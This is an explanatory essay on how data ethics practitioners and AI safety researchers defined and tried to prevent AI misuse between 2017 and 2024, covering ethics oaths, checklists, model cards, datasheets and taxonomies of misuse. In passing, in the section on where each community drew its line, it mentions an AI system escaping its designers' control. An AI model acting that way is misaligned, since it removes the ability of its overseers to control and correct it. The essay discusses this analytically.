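# How data ethics practitioners and AI safety researchers framed misuse, 2017 to 2024, and why they differed

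## The two communities and the systems they worked on

Between 2017 and 2024, two groups worked on preventing the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for harm. Data ethics practitioners build or review data and machine-learning products and try to prevent harm with checklists, documentation and ethics reviews. This group also includes the researchers who designed those tools. The AI safety community consists of researchers, laboratories and funders who worry mainly about severe harm from increasingly capable AI, whether because someone misuses it or because nobody can control it. Both groups wrote about misuse, but they often had different acts in mind. They mostly met separately, and for much of the period they were thinking about different kinds of software.

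### Biased scores and the data ethics movement

Professional bodies for computing and statistics already had codes of ethics that covered data. The subject became urgent after a series of cases in which ordinary commercial software seemed to treat people unfairly. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of the risk scores that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, compared them with what those people went on to do, and concluded that the scores were biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which made the software, rejected the claims and relied on a different definition of fairness. The day after the investigation was published, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil welcomed it in *ProPublica report* (2016), a post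 on her blog mathbabe. She had written about the same class of models in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book due out later that year.

Face analysis was the other early case. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two collections of faces that researchers used to test such software, and that the commercial products misclassified darker-skinned women most often. The paper appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (now FAccT), which became the main academic venue for this kind of work.

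People inside companies were organising at the same time. On 24 September 2017, the financial data company Bloomberg launched the Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing at its annual Data for Good Exchange in New York, with the data company BrightHive and the volunteer network Data for Democracy. More than 2,000 data scientists had already joined the discussion, according to Bloomberg's *Data scientists to develop their own version of the 'Hippocratic Oath'* (2017). Most of their concerns were about collecting data properly and reducing bias, but they also included misuse. Lilian Huang of Data for Democracy asked how researchers could guard against misuse when their research looked neutral.

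### An oath, a code or a checklist

A first draft of the code was ready by 6 February 2018, when the Exchange met in San Francisco. Green (2018), who had helped to write the code, recalled in *Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing* that dozens of people came and hundreds more watched online. The day's discussions produced 20 principles, including one to expect, measure and plan for bias. The organisers hoped for 100,000 signatures. DJ Patil, chief data scientist of the United States under President Obama, wanted the code to give employees the standing to stop a project they thought was wrong.

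An oath might not stop companies from pursuing projects that their data scientists consider unethical. In WIRED's *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?*, AT&T data scientist Rishiraj Pravahan recalled that he and a colleague had refused to work on a project with a company they considered unethical. Their employer respected the refusal but assigned other people and went ahead. O'Neil, who favoured an oath, told Tom Upchurch in *To work for society, data scientists need a hippocratic oath with teeth* that data scientists work for corporations, which can fire them. An academic paper, *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, later concluded that an oath would penalise workers more than companies and protect users little, though the proposals might still help to change the industry's culture.

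Schaun Wheeler, a data scientist at a marketing company, had a more basic complaint. In HackerNoon's *On the difficulty of creating a data science code of ethics*, he argued that a code is only words unless somebody can punish those who break it, and that data science had no community cohesive enough to do so. He also doubted that any code would have prevented the well-known failures, which he attributed to incompetent design rather than any intent to harm. That is a fair reading of the face datasets, but it fits the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke a month later in March 2018, much less well. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had acquired the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent and used it in political campaigns. Jump Associates' *A Groundswell Moment for the Ethics of Data* (2019) describes the reaction as a firestorm, and Facebook's chief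 executive had to testify about the scandal before Congress.

Virginia Eubanks, who had interviewed families subject to automated decisions for her book *Automating Inequality*, objected that representatives of industry and academia had drafted the principles without including the people who faced the most punitive systems. She wrote her own oath, which included a promise not to build any system that overturns an established legal right of the poor. A committee of the US National Academies published another, the *Data Science Oath*.

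By July 2018 Patil himself had become less enthusiastic about oaths. *Of oaths and checklists*, which he wrote for O'Reilly with Mike Loukides and Hilary Mason, argues that people swear an oath once and forget it, that its principles are too broad to act on, and that it says little about how to do things like get informed consent from millions of users. The three worried most that an oath can give cover to people doing unethical work, who reassure themselves that they have signed something. They preferred a short checklist that a team works through before every release. They thought the British government's alternative, a workbook with 46 questions, would ensure that nobody thought about ethics at all. The drafting effort from the Exchange continued as the Global Data Ethics Project, but the field came to rely on tools more like the checklist.

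### Asilomar, Oxford and the laboratories

The AI safety community held its founding meetings slightly earlier. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar in California for a follow-up to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The meeting led to the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23. The best-known ones concern the long term, and include planning against catastrophic risks and strict controls on any system that can improve itself. But the list also covers privacy, and it states that any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent person can check, which is close to what critics of risk scores wanted. The ninth principle gives designers a share of responsibility for the misuse of what they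 build.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford were both well represented at Asilomar. All three of the Cambridge centre's co-founders spoke or sat on panels (CSER, 2017). On 19 and 20 February 2017 the two institutes, with a third from Cambridge, held a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Experts on cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave background talks, and the participants then split up to invent attacks and then defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. A year later the notes had grown into *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report with 26 authors.

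Dario Amodei and Jack Clark came to that workshop from OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. OpenAI's 2018 Charter states its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It also expected to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons. This was a change of tone from its mission statement for 2016 and 2017, which mentioned openly sharing its plans and capabilities, according to a review of its filings by Fortune (2026).

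In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI had around 100 employees at the time, in groups working on capabilities, safety and policy. Amodei, Clark and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind became the best known of the "frontier laboratories", the companies that train the most capable models. Much of the safety community now worked at the companies whose products it worried about. Governments joined in late 2023, when the United Kingdom opened an AI Safety Institute to test such models and the United States announced its own.

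### From single-task software to general-purpose models

A machine learning model is a program fitted to examples so that it can produce outputs for new inputs. This fitting is called training, and the numbers it sets are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples to change what a trained model does. Interface access lets people send inputs to a model on its owner's computers and get outputs back, but does not give them the weights.

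In 2017 most data ethics practitioners dealt with models that did one thing, such as scoring a defendant's risk from facts about them or labelling the gender of a person in a photograph. A reviewer of such a product can find out who will use it, on whom and for what decision, and can measure how often it is wrong for each group of people.

Safety researchers considered a broader range of systems, many of which did not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues covered only technology that was already available, at least as a research demonstration, or plausible within five years. But they observed that the techniques behind recent successes in games, image recognition and speech were often quite general-purpose, and they expected them to spread to many tasks that matter for security. OpenAI's definition of AGI goes much further.

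GPT-NeoX-20B is a language model that the volunteer research group EleutherAI released in 2022. It has 20 billion weights and was trained on more than 825 gigabytes of text, including scientific papers, court opinions, film subtitles and computer code. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the model on reading comprehension, arithmetic, general knowledge and academic subjects from the humanities to the sciences. Nobody reviewing the model could list its users or their purposes in advance. Most models of that size were available only through a paid interface, if at all, but EleutherAI let anyone download the weights. It therefore could not monitor users or cut them off, as a company running an interface can.

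The contrast between the systems the two communities worked on is only approximate. Brundage and colleagues noted that firms were already selling single-purpose services such as image recognition through interfaces, and practitioners were already arguing about social networks, which are not really single-task products. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, both communities had the same general-purpose products to consider.

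| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | ProPublica publishes its investigation of risk scores |
| January 2017 | AI researchers meet at Asilomar |
| February 2017 | Oxford hosts the workshop on "bad actor" risks |
| September 2017 | Bloomberg and its partners launch the Community Principles |
| February 2018 | Data scientists discuss the draft principles in San Francisco; the report on malicious use appears; the conference now called FAccT meets for the first time |
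| March 2018 | The Cambridge Analytica scandal breaks |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| July 2018 | Loukides, Mason and Patil publish their checklist |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2 and holds back the full version |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 2022 | EleutherAI releases the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause in training the largest models |
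| November 2023 | The British and American governments announce AI safety institutes |
| 2024 | Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas present their case against the two-camp picture at a conference on AI ethics |

### How far to trust the labels

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter turned a difference of emphasis between the two communities into a public quarrel. Some of the angriest replies came from researchers who also work on the harms of AI. They thought the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored damage that the industry was already doing.

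Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, begin with that exchange and argue that the picture of two opposed camps is false. They point out that even the usual names are misleading. "Near term" is a poor label for discrimination, which will be around for a long time, and reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it harms. They also count many more than two groups, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people who want AI development to go faster. They find a good deal of common ground, since both sides support impact assessments and believe that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously.

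Bristow and colleagues drew their account of the stereotypes largely from press articles, blogs and social media, and they withheld some references to protect individuals. Their account is good evidence of how the dispute appeared in public, but weaker evidence of how many people held each view. People who fit neither stereotype are easy to find. Black and colleagues, for example, wanted open weights partly because they cared about AI safety. They argued that outsiders cannot study the risks of a model they cannot inspect.

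Some people worked in both groups. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, co-wrote a well-known 2017 study of racial and gender bias in software that learns from text. She also attended the Oxford workshop and co-wrote its report. Another co-author, Peter Eckersley, was from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that O'Reilly's authors suggested as a place for data scientists to take ethical complaints. Clark, who also co-wrote the report, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018, and he listed ethics first among three subjects in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018).

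None of this means that the two communities were ever one. In a 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender objected to talk of a "schism" between them because the word implies that they were once a single community. The available evidence from the early meetings mostly supports her. The attendance list from the Oxford workshop includes none of the speakers or organisers named in the accounts of the two Data for Good events, although Google and Microsoft had staff at both the workshop and the San Francisco meeting.

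## Four meanings of misuse

Writers on AI have used the word "misuse" for at least four kinds of act, which differ in what the user knows, what the user wants, who suffers and what would prevent the harm. A warning label might stop a manager from relying on a test that does not work, for example, but it will not stop a fraudster from cloning a voice.

### The four definitions

*Misapplication* means using a system in good faith for a task, group or setting where it does not work. Suppose a hospital runs diagnostic software on children, but the maker tested it only on adults. The doctors want correct diagnoses and do not know that these are unreliable. The children suffer, and the hospital may lose money too. Better information would prevent most cases like this. Someone has to test the software on the kinds of patients it will be used on and tell the doctors the results.

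*Repurposing* is the use of data or a system by a legitimate organisation for a purpose other than the one its makers intended or the people concerned consented to. For example, an insurer might set its prices using data that people gave to a fitness app. Combatting Bias' *Unintended use*, a page of guidance on research data, gives the common name for this, "function creep". The insurer has an ordinary aim, to price its policies well, and may achieve it. The harm falls on customers who pay more because of data they handed over for another reason. A warning would achieve little, since the insurer already knows that it has changed the purpose. Stopping it takes an enforceable limit, such as a privacy law, a contract, or a rule that the app must delete old data.

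In *harmful intended use*, people use a system as its seller or buyer planned, and that use harms others. Seller and buyer both know what the system does and want it to do so, though they may think the harm justified or deny that it is harm. To prevent it, somebody has to refuse to build, sell or buy the system, or a government has to ban it, because more testing will not help. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, recall that Google faced a rebellion by its employees and decided to stop supplying the American military with AI that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The decision was politically difficult but easy to carry out, because Google only had to let a contract end. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), an article for programmers, points out that workers in this kind of protest objected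 to their work serving a war at all and were not asking for a less biased targeting algorithm.

*Malicious use* is use by someone who aims to harm others or undermine their security. The user understands the tool well enough and wants either the harm itself or something gained through it, such as the victim's savings. The victims often have no connection with the developer or any paying customer. Documentation does not protect them, because the user wants the bad result. Developers can restrict access to the tool, possible victims can improve their defences, and the police can pursue the culprit.

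One way to separate misapplication from the other meanings is to imagine that the system works perfectly for everyone. The hospital's problem would disappear, but the problems with the insurer, the drone strikes and the fraud would remain, and some would be worse. Widder and colleagues proposed a continuum along similar lines, from harm caused by how developers implement a system to harm caused by how people use it.

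The four kinds of misuse can overlap because they depend on different facts. Misapplication depends on whether the system works, repurposing on whether the purpose has changed, harmful intended use on what the seller and buyer planned, and malicious use on what the user is trying to do.

### Where each community drew its line

Data ethics practitioners mostly wrote for honest colleagues. The data science group DrivenData built a small program called deon, which adds a list of ethical questions to a project's files. The list draws heavily on the article by Loukides, Mason and Patil. According to DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, the questions should start discussions among "good-faith actors". One asks whether people understood the uses of their data when they consented, which concerns repurposing. Another asks whether the team has explained the model's shortcomings to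 those who need to know, which guards against misapplication.

The last item on the list is whether the team has tried to identify and prevent "unintended uses and abuse". This question covers both the mistaken manager and the fraudster, although they call for different precautions. It also leaves out harmful intended use, so a team that builds a weapon for an army can answer it truthfully and carry on. An earlier item is about discussing a project's implications with the communities it affects, and they might well object to the project. But no item is about whether the team should build the product at all.

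*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) later made a clearer distinction. The study analysed 265 documents that accompany open models and discuss ethics. About 27% named out-of-scope uses, usually because the model was not designed for them or because the stakes were too high. About 21% warned of malicious use and misuse, which the researchers defined as deliberately using a model to cause harm while aware of its risks and limits. The researchers chose these two categories, so the figures show that developers raised both subjects, but not necessarily that they saw them as distinct.

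The safety community's best-known early definition is much narrower than DrivenData's question. Brundage and colleagues counted as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society. They considered only cases where an individual or organisation deploys AI, or compromises somebody else's AI system, to undermine another party's security. Malicious use therefore includes sabotage, such as altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, even though the attacker did not supply the AI.

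They noted that earlier work on the social effects of AI had paid more attention to "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic bias". So they accepted that the practitioners' problem was a kind of misuse, but left it to others. They also left out AI safety in its technical sense, the effort to make systems do what their designers and users intend without causing unintended harm. This division groups a biased hiring tool with an AI system that escapes its designers' control, because nobody meant either to happen.

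Brundage and colleagues also excluded indirect threats, such as the insecurity that might follow mass unemployment, and system-level threats, which arise when people without malicious aims react to one another. For example, rival developers might neglect safety to keep up, or a conflict might get out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. In their chapter on politics, they also set aside corporate and state control of AI and the distribution of its benefits. They called the indirect and system-level threats "real, important, and urgent", so the exclusions were a way to keep one report manageable. But the exclusions removed most of what a critic like Eubanks cared about, because a welfare agency that automates its decisions is not trying to undermine anyone's security.

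### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) helped to put back some of the threats excluded from the 2018 report, which Dafoe had co-written. It started from the by then standard division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. The paper defined misuse as the unethical use of AI and described malice as only the clearest case, so its definition is wider than the 2018 report's. Its examples are all malicious, though: deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or audio) for political disruption or phishing, and drones turned into bombs.

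Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both ideas direct attention to the last step before the harm. Policymakers then try to change one person, by taking away a malicious user's access or making an engineer more careful. In many situations this would barely change the risk. They suggested that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent but disputed account, its interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring about the First World War.

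A fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 gave them a more recent example. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same incentives.

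The structural view also helps explain repurposing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed the loss of privacy among the possible structural effects of AI, because AI can make it easier to collect, share and make money from data. An insurer that declines to use fitness data may lose its healthiest customers to one that accepts it. Replacing the first insurer's managers would not change that, but a law binding both companies would.

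Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme is less help with harmful intended use. Such use counts as misuse if it is unethical, but the buyer and the critics disagree about whether it is. The 2018 report had called algorithmic bias unintentional misuse, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe called it accidental and thought it a suitable problem for single companies or countries to work on. Their wide definition of misuse did not last. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online follow-up that draws heavily on their work, describes misuse risks as those from AI systems that people use "for some malicious purpose".

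### Malicious use as one area in six

A group based mainly at DeepMind attempted a fuller list for a single technology, the language model. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
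- harms from human-computer interaction, as when people trust a chatbot too much because it seems human
- harms to jobs, to the environment and to people without access to the technology

They drew on AI ethics and AI safety research, news reports, and the work of civil society organisations.

Malicious uses account for four of the 21 risks: cheaper disinformation, fraud and targeted manipulation, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and "illegitimate surveillance and censorship". In all four, somebody intends harm. The group marked these risks as "anticipated", meaning it wanted more analysis of whether and when they would be serious. It marked stereotyping and false information as "observed".

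Misapplication has no area of its own in this taxonomy. Parts of it appear under three other areas: discrimination, where a model may perform worse for some social groups; misinformation, where a user may act on bad medical advice; and human-computer interaction. Grouping risks by how they arise helps developers find remedies, but it is less useful for identifying which users to worry about. The taxonomy omits risks that depend on specific applications, and the application often determines whether a use is a misapplication or a harmful intended use. It also omits risks from superintelligence or from capabilities several years away, which were central concerns for much of the safety community.

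Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that intent is hard to judge. Someone writing a comedy sketch and someone planning a scam might both request an email in the voice of a famous journalist, in the same words. Only the context distinguishes the two requests, and a company that runs a language model often sees very little of it.

*The AI risk repository* (2024) used a later version of this taxonomy as a starting point for sorting the risks in dozens of earlier documents, partly because the taxonomy and its related papers were among the most cited. Malicious use was still one of its six areas.

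### Five hard cases

The table applies these definitions to five cases. "If unethical" means the definition covers the case only for someone who already thinks the use is wrong.

| Case | Which of the four meanings | DrivenData | Brundage and colleagues | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer judges applicants with a smile detector | Misapplication and repurposing | Yes | No | If unethical | No (images) |
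| Police use face recognition that works as sold | Harmful intended use, if unethical | No | Only if police aim to undermine someone's security | If unethical | No (images) |
| A campaign reuses personal data to target voters | Repurposing, sometimes malicious use | Yes | If it aims to manipulate | If unethical | If it aims to manipulate |
| Someone makes sexual images with a face-swapping tool | Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (images) |
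| A state uses surveillance to suppress dissent | Harmful intended use and malicious use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for text |

**The smile detector.** This invented case uses a real detector, a program that finds smiles in photographs. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used the program to illustrate the model card, a short document that states a model's intended uses, measured performance and limits. The people who labelled the training photographs recorded whether a face appeared to smile, not what the person felt. The card therefore lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use. Its suggested uses include finding smiling photos and describing pictures to blind people. The program did particularly badly with older men, often labelling them as smiling when they were not.

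An employer who runs this program on recorded interviews to find friendly applicants is misapplying it, and older men may get an undeserved advantage. The employer is also repurposing it. If smiles did predict who would be pleasant to work with, the employer would no longer be misapplying the program, but applicants could still complain that nobody had asked their permission. Developers expect such uses. Gao and colleagues quote the documentation of a model that guesses personality from text. The documentation warns against using the model for critical decisions about people's employment.

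The definition of misapplication fits poorly when the employer reads the warning and goes ahead, because the employer is no longer ignorant but still does not want to hurt anyone. People who worry about human extinction have encountered the same problem. In the comments on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader placed disasters caused by negligence between accident and misuse, and the employer's case belongs there too. Because the warning did not stop the employer, the remedy would have to be a rule or the threat of a lawsuit.

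Harmful intended use is the only one of the four meanings that requires a prior view about whether the purpose is acceptable, which may be why neither a checklist nor a security report handles it well. Suppose a police force buys a face recognition system, follows the seller's instructions and gets almost no false matches. Mitchell and colleagues noted that the people who run a surveillance system may care most about the faces it misses, while the people it watches may care most about false matches. A good model card would report both rates, but neither rate helps someone who thinks the police should not be identifying everyone at a demonstration. That person would consider a more accurate system worse, while a supporter of the police would deny that there is any misuse.

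Some researchers made this point with satire. In *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a fictional company turns elderly volunteers into food. When it runs short of volunteers, it uses computer vision to select people who look over 60 and have few social connections. No improvement in the age estimates would make this acceptable. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), satirizes research into aligning AI with human values. It offers a language model that selects people for mulching according to the values of any society, including societies that would rather mulch immigrants than the old.

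**Political targeting.** Both communities would object to the Cambridge Analytica affair, but they would start from different facts. A practitioner using DrivenData's list would ask what Facebook's users had agreed to. Brundage and colleagues were more interested in the messages, and imagined campaigns that send personalised disinformation to voters in swing districts. Either problem can occur without the other. A campaign might take data without consent and use it to send voters accurate information about a candidate's tax policy, which is repurposing but hard to call malicious. If a campaign got full consent for political advertising and then lied to people, a practitioner checking the consent form would find nothing wrong.

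Someone who makes a face-swapped sexual image of a person without consent may want entertainment or money more than the victim's distress. This can still reasonably be called malicious use, because making the image itself harms the victim. Brundage and colleagues judged harm from the victim's point of view, which supports that reading. Although their definition covers the women in the face-swapped pornographic videos that spread in late 2017, they treated those videos mainly as an early sign that people would no longer be able to believe what they see.

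The software's developers see the same act as an unintended use. Widder and colleagues interviewed 11 members of an open-source face-swapping project that bans sexual content from its forums and refuses to support people who make it without consent. Its leaders thought they could do little more, because their licence allows anyone to use the code for any purpose and anyone who disliked a filter could delete it from their own copy. One participant pointed out that a company that processes pictures on its own servers can enforce a filter. Sites that host code can also impose some restrictions. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) proposed changing the site's rules to address tools for making deceptive or sexual deepfakes while still allowing legitimate uses of the technology.

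**State surveillance.** The 2018 report's account of malicious use covers governments that use automated surveillance to suppress dissent, as well as criminals and terrorists. In one of its fictional scenarios, an office worker writes angry posts about corruption and buys materials for a protest, including smoke bombs. A police officer comes to his office because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat. The system is doing what the state bought it to do, so this is both harmful intended use and malicious use.

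Avinash's case differs from that of the police force with good face recognition only in its aim, and both could involve the same software. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance tools can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens, and that the difference may be one of degree or of safeguards. Weidinger and colleagues rely on the word "illegitimate" to mark the difference. They observe that social networks already use language models to find hate speech, and that a government could use similar classifiers to find its critics. Neither group explains who should decide which uses are legitimate, and a government that jails its critics will usually say that it is protecting public order. The usual defences against malicious users are also weak against a state, which controls the police and can often build or buy the technology itself. Brundage and colleagues aim their proposals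 for political security at democracies, and describe stopping authoritarian governments from making full use of AI as "an even more daunting challenge".

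## Intended use in checklists, datasheets and model cards

Data ethics practitioners tried to prevent misuse mainly through documentation. A team fills in a checklist while it builds a product, and can then publish a datasheet about its data or a model card about its model for potential users. These documents work best against misapplication. Some also include a line about abuse, which is much harder to fill in usefully, especially when nobody can say in advance what a system is for.

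### Two checklists and the operating theatre

Loukides, Mason and Patil took the idea for their 2018 checklist from the surgeon Atul Gawande, who wrote *The Checklist Manifesto*. Surgical teams know to scrub their hands, operate on the correct leg and remove the sponges before closing the wound, but people under stress still forget. Gawande found that a short list of such basics almost eliminated these mistakes. The O'Reilly checklist applies the same reasoning to software. Each item is a "have we done this?" question that leaves little room for evasion. The team reads the list at the start of a project, so the requirements do not come as a surprise, and ticks every box before each release.

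The first of the checklist's 13 questions is "Have we listed how this technology can be attacked or abused?" Five of the remaining 12 concern bias and fairness, and three concern consent. The other four cover the diversity of the team, redress for people the product harms, the ability to shut the product down, and the security of users' data. Of these 12, only the question on data security obviously involves someone with bad intentions.

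A surgical checklist is useful when everyone agrees on the right action but somebody might forget it. It cannot protect a patient from a surgeon who means harm or from an unnecessary operation. Testing error rates for different groups of users suits a checklist because few teams would object to it and many would forget. The question about abuse is less suited to one, because a team can answer it truthfully after jotting down a few possible abuses, and no other item obliges the team to act on them. Loukides, Mason and Patil accepted that a team's analysis might be inadequate, but thought it useful that the team had at least recorded that it had done one.

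DrivenData's deon checklist has 21 items, sorted by project stage from data collection to deployment. Misuse comes last, as item E.4. That probably reflects the order of the stages more than the importance of the subject, because people can only misuse a model once they have it. E.4 is in one respect more demanding than O'Reilly's first question, because the team should take steps to prevent unintended uses and abuse, and plan how to monitor them after deployment. DrivenData does not suggest any steps, explaining that such a general list cannot recommend specific actions. It also encourages teams to delete items that do not apply or mark them "N/A", which is sensible advice for the "good-faith actors" it has in mind, though a careless team could use it to skip the hard questions.

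In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) were wary of comparing AI fairness checklists to medical ones. They noted that surgeons at first refused to use checklists, and that airline pilots had skipped or bundled items, with catastrophic results. They also thought yes-or-no items make complicated decisions look like simple compliance. They preferred the example of structural engineering, where a checklist confirms that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody could have listed beforehand.

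The group held interviews and design workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Work on fairness at these companies was mostly ad hoc and depended on a few passionate employees. The practitioners thought a checklist could give those employees some official backing if it fitted how their teams already worked and the organisation supported it. The study was about fairness, so it is only indirect evidence on misuse, but an employee who worries about abuse probably needs the same backing. A follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, deals with the risk that a checklist general enough for every product is too vague for any particular one.

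### The model card, field by field

Checklists stay inside the organisation, but a model card is for outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues designed it as a document of one or two pages with nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the main uses, the main users, and the uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect how well the model works.
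- Metrics: how the developers measured performance, and why they chose those measures.
- Evaluation data: which datasets they tested the model on, and why.
- Training data: the same information about the data they trained it on, as far as they can share it.
- Quantitative analyses: the results for each factor, and for combinations such as age with gender.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms, and any especially fraught uses.
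- Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the tests.

Most of this concerns how well the model works and for whom. Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope entry on warning labels for food and toys, and on disclaimers for electronic components. Their examples include a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a notice that a classifier handles only black-and-white images, with a pointer to the same group's classifier for colour images. Both are for a reader who has chosen the wrong model by mistake and would welcome a better one.

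Malicious use would fit best in the ethical considerations section of a model card, where developers should try to identify whom the model might harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If they cannot tell, they should record that they considered these harms. The suggested questions do not cover who might want to cause harm or what such a person would need.

One of the paper's two sample cards describes a classifier that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Its developers meant it to help human moderators and to give feedback to people writing comments. They advised against letting it moderate a site by itself or using it to judge individuals. The warning against automated moderation is useful because a website short of moderators might be tempted to try it. The test results also support this warning, because the first version did badly on sentences containing words such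 as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version treated these terms much more evenly.

Mitchell and colleagues expected a card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. The most important decision about misuse, whether to release the model at all, therefore comes before anyone fills in the card, and the card has no separate field to explain it. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. They recommend outside audits and adversarial testing too, and laboratories later reported such tests in their much longer system cards.

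### Tasks to avoid

*Model Cards* was meant to complement an earlier proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which lists questions for people who publish data. One is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Another is whether anything about the data's composition or collection could lead a future user to treat people unfairly.

Published answers show that people interpret the first question differently. *RedCaps* (2021), a collection of captioned pictures from Reddit, answers specifically that nobody should use the data to recognise faces, to guess people's age or ethnicity, or to make decisions about mortgages, job applications or criminal sentences. Its makers also left out forums mainly for sharing pictures of people, which helps somewhat even if a user ignores the datasheet.

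By contrast, *VisualOverload* (2025), a test of how well models understand crowded scenes, bans all harmful purposes, including surveillance, discrimination and harassment. Hardly anyone could disagree with this, but it does not help an honest user find the limits of the data. *UniGeoSeg* (2025) and *VLRS-Bench* (2026), two datasets for software that interprets aerial and satellite images, give "N/A" as their answer. The question surely applied, because armies analyse such images too. Four datasheets are too few to show which sort of answer is typical.

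### A smile detector and a language model

The intended-use section works well for some models and badly for others. The table compares Mitchell and colleagues' entries for the smile detector with an attempt to fill in the same entries for a general language model such as GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Entry | Smile detector | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people | Writing and analysing text |
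| Main users | Younger audiences in particular | Anyone who can type a request |
| Out-of-scope uses | Detecting emotion | Fraud, harassment and malware; high-stakes decisions; any use that nobody has tested |
| Factors | Age and gender, with skin type, camera and lighting still to test | Language, subject, wording of the request, people mentioned, and many more |
| Measures of error | Four error rates, each for age and gender groups | A different measure for each task |

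The smile detector's out-of-scope entry is useful because readers might otherwise reasonably assume that a program that finds smiles also finds happiness. The entry depends on the detector having a narrow intended use and a few similar uses to rule out. A language model's main use covers nearly anything that people do with text, so its developer has to list bad purposes, such as fraud, instead of unsuitable tasks. Such warnings are less useful because honest readers learn nothing from them and fraudsters will ignore them.

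Real cards have the same problem. Gao and colleagues found that about half of the out-of-scope warnings in the documents they studied concerned critical tasks, such as making decisions about people or producing factually correct text, and nearly a third concerned how people deploy a model. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, lists "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. This is good advice, but it leaves the customer to do the review that Mitchell and colleagues expected the developer to finish before publishing the card. The developer may have little choice, since only the customer knows what the model will be used for.

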